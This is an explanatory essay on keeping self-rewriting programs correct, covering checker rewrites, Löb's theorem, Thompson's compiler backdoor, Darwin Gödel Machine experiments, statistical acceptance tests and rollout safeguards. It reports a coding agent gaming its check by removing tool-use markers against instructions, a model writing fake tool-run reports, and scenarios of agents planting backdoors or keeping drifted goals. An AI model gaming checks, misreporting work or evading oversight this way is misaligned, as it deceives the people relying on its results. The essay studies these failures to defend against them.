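| 2 | Replace the sorting check with the single line `return ACCEPT` | Second check, with the typo | Accepted |
| 3 | Replace insertion sort with the empty function | `return ACCEPT` | Accepted |
| 4 | Bring back the good sorting check, after the programmer has corrected the typo | Second check, now correct | Rejected |

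The last rejection happens because the newest accepted code serves as the reference version. The good sorting check rejects some routines that `return ACCEPT` accepts, so the two are not equivalent. Correcting the typo therefore prevents the good check from replacing the useless one. Someone has to work outside the loop to restore the original from a saved copy.

The line `return REJECT` is just as fast and would also have passed. It would have prevented any further changes to the sorting routine, which is a much smaller loss.

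The second check could fail even without a typo. If it compares verdicts correctly but uses only working sorting routines as tests, a sorting check rewritten as `return ACCEPT` will match the good check every time. Adding the empty function to the tests would catch that rewrite, but not one that rejects the empty function and accepts everything else. A sorting check takes whole programs as input, and these vary far more than lists of numbers, so a sample of them covers much less.

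### A candidate that runs the check on itself

A candidate can also exploit the check without changing it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a program q that contains the check and can refer to its own code:

```
q:   run the check on q
     if the check accepts q, return the wrong answer
     if the check rejects q, return the right answer
```

The check is wrong whichever verdict it gives, and the same argument applies to any check that always finishes and gives a definite answer. Letting the check make random choices doesn't help. Moser and colleagues show that if a randomised check were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a program could simulate all of the check's coin flips to get a perfect check, which cannot exist.

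A time limit avoids the problem. The check runs each candidate for a fixed number of steps and rejects any that haven't finished. The check takes longer than that, so q cannot run it and still answer in time. Rejecting q loses a correct candidate but does no damage. The guarantee then covers only what a candidate does within the limit.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite its own checker, provided that it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with two programs. One works on a task, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs about the whole machine. A rewrite may replace both programs and even the utility function, the formula that scores how well the machine is doing. Only the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming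 data, can't be rewritten.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever people know about the machine's surroundings. Before a rewrite can run, the searcher must prove this target theorem:

```
expected utility of switching to the new code now
        >  expected utility of keeping the old code and searching on
```

This differs from an equivalence check, because the new code may give different outputs if they lead to a higher score.

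The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the old code might find later. Schmidhuber argues that if switching now is still better, the rewrite is the best available, not just a small improvement. The same reasoning addresses the worry that a later rewrite could undo the benefits of an earlier one, because the proof of the earlier rewrite already had to account for later ones. The machine also cannot adopt a new utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing, because the proof must use the current function.

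Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. If they did, the searcher could prove any rewrite worthwhile, as with the false proofs in Lean. But consistency doesn't protect a real machine if the axioms describe the wrong hardware, as one of LARK's definitions did before its developers corrected it. A Gödel machine with such an axiom could correctly derive that a rewrite would help, and then run code that does harm.

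The proof searcher must also be correct. Schmidhuber gives it six instructions for building proofs, designed to prevent invalid steps. A short built-in routine then checks for the target theorem and hands control to the new code. If either part has a bug, a single false proof can lead the machine to replace the searcher, the axioms and the routine together. Schmidhuber counts the absence of any unmodifiable software as an advantage because the machine can improve every part of itself, but it also means that no part of the software is certain to survive a bad rewrite.

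### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms and a faultless searcher, a program has trouble proving that it can trust a successor with the same proof system. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement S:

```
If the system proves     "if S has a proof, then S is true",
then the system proves   S.
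```

The first line means that the system's proofs can be trusted. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this line only for statements S that it can prove anyway. For example, if it proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself, as q does: "If L has a proof, then S is true."

1. Suppose L has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of S.
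2. The system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if L has a proof, then S has a proof".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if S has a proof, then S is true". Joining the two gives "if L has a proof, then S is true", which is L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by the first step so does S.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and the same proof system. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent must prove that "if the successor proves an action safe, then it is safe," even for actions the agent hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to work out the successor's safety proofs in advance, which would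 defeat the purpose of building a faster successor.

The agent can justify trusting a weaker system. If it starts with ten extra axioms, each stating that the system built so far can be trusted, it can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. After ten rewrites, no extra axioms are left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for some agents that reason purely by logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

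### How far the obstacle reaches

A program that is only replacing its proof checker with a faster one can avoid all this by proving that the old and new checkers give the same verdict on every input. This proof is only about the two pieces of code and doesn't require the accepted theorems to be true. The new checker is then as reliable as the old one, but it will also accept any false proof that the old one accepted.

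The Gödel machine can have trouble justifying the same change because its standard is different. Schmidhuber expects that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Critics reply that a faster searcher will find proofs that the slower one would never have reached, and that the machine will rewrite itself because of them. To prove that this is good, the machine must rely on proofs it hasn't seen. The critics' argument is informal and shows only that the obvious justification fails, not that a Gödel machine could never improve itself. An equivalence check needs no such justification because it doesn't test whether finding more proofs would be good.

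| Proposed proof checker | What the old system must prove | Does Löb's theorem block the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the same proofs faster | The verdicts match on every input | No |
| Accepts shorter proofs of the same theorems | Each short proof expands into one that the old checker accepts | No |
| Accepts only some of the old proofs | The old checker accepts everything that the new one accepts | No |
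| Adds axioms that the old system cannot prove | Everything that the new system proves is true | Yes |

If a new checker must be exactly equivalent to the old one, the program can't repair a soundness bug. A rule that lets the new checker be stricter would allow the repair, but the fastest checker that satisfies this rule rejects everything. So the developer also has to require that the new checker still accepts a large collection of valid proofs.

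A specialist in verified compilers has proposed avoiding the case in the last row. The developer chooses one proof system at the start, and every later version of the program must come with a proof in that system, so nobody has to show that a new system is consistent. This works well for a program that speeds up fixed functions, because the program loses only some possible speedups when the chosen system cannot prove them correct.

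However, the proposal makes an exception that lets a program offer a proof that a suitable proof exists, instead of the proof itself. This causes trouble because Löb's theorem restricts the step from "S has a proof" to S, so a checker that always allows that step is using a stronger system than the one chosen at the start. The developer can avoid this by requiring the full proof.

Fixing the proof system also doesn't let an agent predict what its successors will decide. A compiler does the same job in every generation, so each version can have its own proof. People who take Löb's obstacle seriously are thinking of an AI whose millionth successor uses ideas that the first could not understand. Because the first AI can't analyse that design in detail, it would need a general argument that each generation builds only safe successors, and the obstacle arises in making that argument.

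Experts disagree about whether real AI systems will need such an argument. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked experts to review work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky did this research. One reviewer expected practical systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps. The reviewer also suggested that an agent could start with enough extra axioms for any finite number of rewrites, or could improve separate components while preserving fairly weak properties. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that fails. The institute had tried the component approach and found that it didn't help, and Soares thought a finite supply of axioms left the underlying problem unsolved. But Soares agreed that people would probably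 not prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. The reviewer's suggestions seem adequate for today's kernel optimisers, whose components have fixed jobs.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers show how a proof can carry over from one generation to the next. Let S be the source code of a compiler that someone has proved correct, and let c₀ be a first working copy of it. Compiling S with c₀ gives c₁, compiling S with c₁ gives c₂, and so on.

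```
First theorem:   for every program s, c₀(s) behaves as s does
Next step:       if cₙ is correct, then cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(S) behaves as S does,
                 and S describes a correct compiler, so cₙ₊₁ is correct
```

Every later compiler is correct by mathematical induction. One theorem about compilers applies to all of them because a compiler is itself a program that can be compiled.

The induction doesn't guarantee further speedup. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, c₁ and c₂ are identical, because both come from compiling S the same way. For further improvement, someone has to change S, and each new S needs its own proof.

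CakeML is a verified compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so the resulting machine code came with a proof and no unverified compiler took part. CompCert can't do this, because it compiles C but is written mainly in Rocq's own language. CakeML's theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory. Taken literally, the theorem would also allow a compiler whose programs always stop immediately with a memory error, so the developers still need tests to show that compiled programs are useful.

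If the first theorem is false, the rest of the induction fails too. Suppose the proof about c₀ treated numbers as unlimited, and so allowed c₀ to shift an 8-bit number before copying it into 16 bits, and that S doubles an 8-bit number to calculate how far a program should jump. In c₁, that line turns 200 into 144 instead of 400. The first compiler calculated jumps correctly, so c₁ has a new fault that appears nowhere in the source code. It still correctly compiles small programs whose jumps are all short. But S is a long program, so c₂ will probably jump to the wrong places and crash.

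### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's remedy

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deliberate fault of this kind in the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The attack has four steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that it inserts both of these changes whenever it compiles the compiler.
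3. Compile this source code and install the result.
4. Put the original source code back.

Anyone who now recompiles the clean source code gets another corrupted compiler. Reviewers can read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, and a proof about the source code would still be valid. The induction fails because c₀ does not do what its source code describes. A blind search for speed is very unlikely to produce this attack, but a capable agent that can modify the compiler could produce it on purpose.

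David Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler T to test a suspect compiler c:

```
x₁ = T(S)       compile the suspect compiler's source code with T
x₂ = x₁(S)      compile the same source code with the result
compare x₂ with c(S), bit by bit
```

The machine code of x₁ will differ from that of c, because a different compiler produced it. But if T and c both compile code faithfully, x₁ and c do the same job, so they must produce identical output when they compile S. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the widely used GCC. T can be old and slow, since the developer needs it only for the test.

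A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the output. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, unless T contains the same trap. It doesn't show that the source code is correct, so the method would pass the line `return ACCEPT` if both compilers translated it faithfully. The method is most useful alongside a proof about the source code, because such a proof can't detect a corrupted compiler.

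### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI agent are improvements, so their system tests the changes instead. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent rewrites this code but cannot change the model. Each new version tries a set of programming tasks, and the system archives any version that can still edit code, so that later versions can be built from it.

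After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on, so the gains did not come only from fitting the tests. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0%.

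The archive also kept agents that scored worse than their parents, and the line leading to the best agent included two of them. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both. Keeping them is reasonable for an experiment in a closed environment, because adding an agent to the archive doesn't put it into use.

In another run, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in its agents, whose language model sometimes wrote a realistic report of running a tool, such as a set of tests, without running it. To detect this, the researchers added markers to the records of real tool use, and a scoring function looked for those markers in the model's text. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers instead of fixing the fault, so the scoring function had nothing to find. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*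 notes that the instructions had explicitly forbidden this.

The researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and such exploits were more frequent when they didn't. But the evidence still passed through code that the agents could rewrite. An unchanged checker can therefore stop working because its inputs have changed. Sakana AI found the exploit by reading the stored record of changes, which did not affect the agents' scores.

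### What later self-rewriting agents do

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop further by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) states that the Darwin and Huxley machines both keep the evaluation standard fixed and outside the loop. That protects the standard from rewriting, but a fixed test can become too easy, and agents can still learn to exploit it.

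Iacob and colleagues let the evaluators evolve too, under restrictions. Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents. At a checkpoint, a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of cases with known answers. The system then deletes every earlier score that depended on the old evaluator. The agents cannot change the code that runs the tests and records the scores.

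If the measured score of each evaluator is within η of its true score on the fixed cases, choosing the highest measured score guarantees

```
true score of new evaluator  ≥  true score of old evaluator − 2η
```

If the error is at most 2 percentage points, a replacement can therefore make the evaluator at most 4 points worse on the fixed cases. The formula doesn't cover kinds of work that those cases leave out.

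The results are mixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks when the evaluators evolved and 75.0% when they stayed fixed. The evolving evaluator supplemented ordinary tests in that search. For writing mathematical proofs, where the search relied on the evaluator alone, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. But the judges included the evaluator that had evolved with the agent. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the apparent advantage may come from agents learning to score well with their own evaluator.

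Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in evolved reviewers of scientific papers. A reviewer that had evolved without this correction accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After each replacement of a reviewer, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The chosen reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known answers 80% of the time. This is similar to adding known failures to a test set, but nobody had established that all those AI-written papers were bad.

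### Keeping the checker fixed or allowing verified changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. For most self-optimising programs, this is the better choice. A fixed checker keeps its bugs until a person repairs them, but a bad rewrite elsewhere in the program can't remove the checker. Leaving the checker unoptimised may also sacrifice little speed. If checking a finished proof takes 5% of the total time and searching for it takes the rest, even an instant checker would save only 5%.

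The program can still optimise the proof searcher and the code that selects which candidates to try first, because the fixed checker tests the results. But code that prepares the evidence, such as the markers in Sakana's experiment, has to stay fixed too, because errors in it can cause false acceptances.

Testing is different, since running the tests may take most of the time and a fixed harness can hold back the whole search. If the developer does allow changes to the checker, they should meet stricter conditions than other rewrites:

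1. The old checker verifies a proof that the new one never accepts anything the old one would reject. The new checker takes no part in this decision.
2. Both versions judge the same frozen collection of good and bad candidates, and the developer compares their verdicts with a protected set of right answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes such a comparison because a reported gain may otherwise come from a change in the test.
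3. The developer compiles the new checker with two unrelated compilers and runs both copies on the collection. If their verdicts differ, one of the compilers may have introduced a fault.
4. A process that the program cannot alter installs the new checker and keeps a copy of the old one. For a trial period, a candidate needs approval from both.

A checker that accepts more than the old one, because it has a looser tolerance or a new axiom, fails the first condition. A person then has to decide whether the new standard is acceptable.

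## Managing a long series of rewrites

Even if the checker never changes, a program that rewrites itself 10,000 times has 10,000 chances to accept a wrong rewrite. A check that is reliable enough for one rewrite may be far too weak for the whole series.

### How errors accumulate

Let e be the chance that one round of the loop installs code that is not equivalent to the code it replaces. It depends on the check and also on the size of the search, because choosing the fastest candidate raises the risk. If the rounds are independent, all N of them go right with probability (1 − e)^N, so

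```
P(at least one wrong rewrite)  =  1 − (1 − e)^N     (about N × e when that is small)
```

| Chance of error per rewrite | 100 rewrites | 10,000 rewrites | 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 rewrites, a developer needs an error rate of about one in a million per rewrite. Showing this by experience alone would take about 3 million rewrites without a mistake, which is 300 times as long as the series.

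Errors can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the checker has a bug that every search will find, and that it otherwise makes no mistakes. Each rewrite then has a 1% chance of being wrong, as in the first row of the table, but either all the rewrites are wrong or none are.

| Over 10,000 rewrites | Unrelated errors | One shared bug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong rewrite | nearly 100% | 1% |
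| Average number of wrong rewrites | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong rewrites when something does go wrong | about 100 | all 10,000 |

A shared cause is much better for a developer who must avoid even a single failure, because the risk grows with the number of checkers rather than the number of rewrites. If the developer installs 50 new versions of the checker over the years, and each has its own 1% chance of such a bug, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 40%.

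### The case for proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper on Löb's theorem, Yudkowsky argued that because an AI might change itself a billion times, each change must not add a significant independent risk of catastrophe. Testing leaves such a risk, because each rewrite could fail on an input nobody tried. Proofs avoid this if their axioms are true, because the billionth theorem is then as reliable as the first.

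Yudkowsky therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for any change that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that interprets an AI's goals. He was discussing certain kinds of change at certain stages of development, and he assumed that a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about it to hold.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, replied that statistics can also give extremely strong guarantees. For example, if each test gives a score between 0 and 1, 1.2 million independent tests put the measured average within 0.01 of the true average, with a chance of error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky answered that such a guarantee holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real inputs.

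Such a guarantee also covers only the average. A developer would need about 3 billion passed tests to show that disastrous failures are rarer than one in a billion.

### Dividing a fixed amount of risk

Another commenter pointed out that the risk per rewrite can start fairly high if it falls quickly. If the first rewrite has a 1% risk, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total never reaches 2%. Someone then asked what would make the risks fall like that.

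A developer can make them fall by using a stricter test each time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test that a new version scores better on average. They fix the total risk δ in advance and allow attempt number k a share of it:

```
share for attempt k  =  δ / (k × (k + 1))
```

Attempt k gets a share of δ equal to δ/k − δ/(k + 1). The middle terms cancel when the shares are added, so they never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045%, and the 10,000th about one in two billion. The chance of ever accepting a version that is not an improvement stays below 5%, even if the attempts influence each other.

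The extra strictness requires fewer additional comparisons than one might expect. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 needs about 2,400 comparisons for a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 7,600 on the 10,000th. But they state that their guarantee does not limit the damage from rare catastrophic failures, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to critical code.

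Their simulations show mixed benefits. In one set of 2,000 series of 40 rounds, a quick screening test alone accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the series. Their method accepted none, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons, and an ordinary test with a 5% limit on every attempt did just as well with fewer comparisons. In a second set, their method cut the share of series with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect, and it also missed some real improvements.

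Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes an imperfect check has to reject. Suppose a check scores each proposed change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. To wrongly accept at most one unsafe change in a million proposals, the check needs a cutoff so high that it accepts only about 87 of every million safe changes. A sound verifier that can prove that half of the safe changes are safe would accept 500,000.

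These numbers depend heavily on the overlap between the curves. If the centres were six standard deviations apart, the same check would accept 89% of safe changes. Repeating a noisy measurement can separate the curves, but not if an unsafe change always passes the same tests as a safe one. The verifier also has to be sound. In an experiment on the small language model GPT-2, Scrivens's verifier accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee relied on unproven estimates of constants.

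### Relying on repair

Steinhardt also suggested letting steps towards failure and steps away from it balance out. Let X measure a program's condition, from 0 (permanent failure) to 1 (perfect). If no step lowers the expected value of X, the chance of never failing is at least the current value of X, because X cannot exceed 1 and so its expected value at any later step is at most the chance that it is still above zero. A program at 0.9 would have at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of rewrites.

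Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the Löb problem, thought this mostly restated the goal without explaining how to reach it. When a program only optimises itself, a rewrite can only preserve or damage the output, so rewriting never raises X and something else has to repair the damage.

Other critics of the case for proof pointed out that people and companies change themselves constantly without proofs and correct many of their mistakes. They also argued that developers could slow a program's growth enough to steer it. Yudkowsky replied that people do not make billions of successive changes to themselves, so their record does not show that ordinary care is enough. Slowing down is also difficult for a developer who is racing a competitor.

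Suppose one rewrite in 10,000 introduces a fault, and a review after every 1,000 rewrites finds 90% of the faults present. Without reviews, the program has an average of ten faults after 100,000 rewrites. With reviews, the average never rises above about 0.11, because a fault missed by one review will probably be found by the next. But if the reviews miss 10% of faults because they can't detect that type, those faults are never removed. The program then has an average of one hidden fault after 100,000 rewrites, and the average keeps growing.

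Fallenstein described a similar problem with goals. Human operators might rescue an AI from an obvious breakdown every 50,000 rewrites or so, until it learned to rewrite itself reliably. It would then preserve whatever goals it had at that point. The operators would have repaired every breakdown, but they might not have noticed that the AI's goals had changed.

| Kind of error | Does repair after release deal with it? |
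|---|---|
| Crash or obviously wrong output | Yes, if the harm before the repair is small |
| Slightly worse output on many inputs | Only if someone measures quality precisely enough |
| Wrong output on very rare inputs | Often not, because it may go unnoticed for years |
| Fault in the code that detects or repairs faults | No, unless a separate system is watching |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | No |

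Most errors in an ordinary GPU kernel belong in the first two rows, so testing with careful repair is a reasonable policy. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the last two rows. Even there, a proof helps only if its theorem rules out the harm, and nobody has yet formally defined what it would mean for a complex AI system to keep its goals.

### Drift

A series of rewrites can also go wrong without a single false acceptance. Suppose the check compares each new version with the one before it and allows a difference of 1%. Every rewrite may pass correctly, and the differences can still multiply:

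```
100 rewrites, each 1% higher:   1.01^100  =  2.70
100 rewrites, each 1% lower:    0.99^100  =  0.37
```

If the differences were random, they would partly cancel, and the typical change after 100 rewrites would be around 10%. But a search for speed is less likely to produce random differences. For example, a program that adds up a long list of positive numbers can save time by ignoring a few of the smallest. Each rewrite that does this lowers the total, so the differences add up.

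Exact equality carries over from one rewrite to the next. If the second version gives the same output as the first, and the third gives the same output as the second, then the third matches the first. "Within 1%" doesn't carry over, because the third version can be within 1% of the second without being within 1% of the first.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on the same effect in medicine, called "bio-creep". A regulator approves each new version of a medical product if it is not much worse than the last, and quality slowly declines. Their own rule avoids this by requiring an improvement every time. But an equivalent rewrite leaves correctness unchanged, so a self-optimising program can't apply that rule to correctness. It has to require equality or allow a small loss.

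The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original. The total difference stays within 1% on the tested inputs, however many rewrites there are. As the program gets faster, this takes increasingly longer than comparing each candidate with the current version. If the original takes 50 milliseconds per test and the current version takes 1, comparing an equally fast candidate on 3,000 tests takes 6 seconds against the current version and 153 seconds against the original.

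Storing the original's answers avoids most of that computation, but only for a fixed set of inputs, and the search may overfit to them. A good compromise is to test every candidate against stored answers and run the original on new inputs only for the candidate about to go into use. The developer could instead divide the tolerance among the rewrites, allowing each of 100 rewrites about 0.01%, but a limit that tight would reject many correct rewrites that change the order of addition.

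The original also has to remain available, which may require keeping an old compiler or library. If the developer deliberately changes what the function should do, a person should approve a new original. The newest accepted rewrite should not become the original automatically.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how changes to the software that runs Claude made its answers worse for several weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

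| Began | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Corrected from 4 September |
| 25 August | A speed optimisation sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Rolled back on 2 September |
| 26 August | A fast method for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

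The third fault most resembles a faulty rewrite. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then chooses among the most likely ones. On Google's AI processors, Anthropic found these with an approximate method because it was much faster than an exact one. The method was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely tokens in the group, where they hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model settings, it gave completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

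An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Its engineers later traced that problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. Suppose the top probability is 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step uses 0.4010 as the cutoff and another compares the rounded value with it, even the most likely token falls below the cutoff.

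In August 2025 the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed the fault in the approximate method. A check on the August change alone could easily have missed this, because the new code did fix the rounding. The formula for independent errors doesn't describe this case, since the failure came from a combination of changes made months apart.

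Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its usual evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Releasing changes to a small group first had not exposed it either. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The token fault was also hard to reproduce because it could disappear when someone turned on a debugging tool.

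A model's ability to recover from errors can hide a fault. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and a new version handles 10,000 requests. About 500 answers will be bad, give or take 22. A fault that spoiled another 80 would stand out, but if the model recovered nine times out of ten, only eight more answers would be bad, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. Comparing the approximate method's chosen tokens directly with the exact method's would be far more sensitive, provided the comparison ran inside the full serving software at the batch sizes in real use.

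Anthropic switched to the exact method and used 32-bit arithmetic for some other steps, accepting a small loss of speed. It found that the exact method was much faster than it had been, so there was little reason left to use the approximation. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

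### After a rewrite passes

A developer can treat acceptance by the check as permission to begin a trial, with five safeguards:

1. *Run the old and new versions side by side on live inputs.* The program uses only the old version's output until the trial ends. This tests the inputs that users really send, including combinations that no test generator would produce. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. The new version must not send messages or change shared data during the trial, or every action would happen twice.

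2. *Release in stages.* The new version might handle 1% of requests, then 10%, then all of them, with a wait at each stage. The first group should include every type of hardware and the main kinds of request. Only one change should be at an early stage at a time, because overlapping releases make it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

3. *Keep a version that separate code can restore.* The program must not be able to alter that code or the saved copy, for the same reason that it should not control its own checker. The copy needs the matching compiler, libraries and settings as well as the source code. The developer should practise restoring it, since an untested backup may not work.

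4. *Log each change with its evidence.* The record should include the old and new code, the test inputs, the results or proof, the version of the checker, and the measured speed. Wu and colleagues also require a record of failed and interrupted attempts, and they reserve each attempt's share of the risk before looking at any results. Otherwise a program could restart the count after a failure and keep trying until a bad candidate passed by luck.

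5. *Limit the number of changes between full reviews.* If one rewrite in 10,000 is wrong, a limit of 100 keeps the risk between reviews at about 1%. At each review, the developer compares the current program with the original, tests recent changes together, and asks whether old workarounds and approximations are still needed.

The limit also makes faults easier to trace. With 100 changes since the last good version, a developer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first bad change, and repeat. Seven tests are enough if the fault appears reliably. This search finds the change that made the fault visible, which may not be the change that caused it. In Anthropic's case, it would have identified the removal of the workaround, although the approximate method was already faulty.

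These safeguards delay every speedup, and running two versions during a trial can double the computation required. A developer can reduce the extra computation by running only a sample of requests through both versions, but rare faults will then take longer to find.

### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring old code changes only what the program does next. It can't make leaked information secret again or correct outputs already in use. If a faulty kernel produces 1,000 wrong outputs a day, a rollback after nine days leaves 9,000 of them in use. Some may have entered databases or affected payments, and others may have helped train a new model, which will keep the effects even after the kernel is removed.

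Later rewrites may depend on the faulty one too. The search may have chosen them because they were fast in combination with the faulty rewrite, or tested them against its output. The developer then has to return to the last version before the fault and recheck every later rewrite, which is much easier with a complete log. Wu and colleagues add that restoring a checkpoint does not recover the resources already used or the improvements the search might have found on another path.

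Before an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the program can wait for the old version to produce the same output as the new one. Those actions lose the speedup, but all others can keep it.
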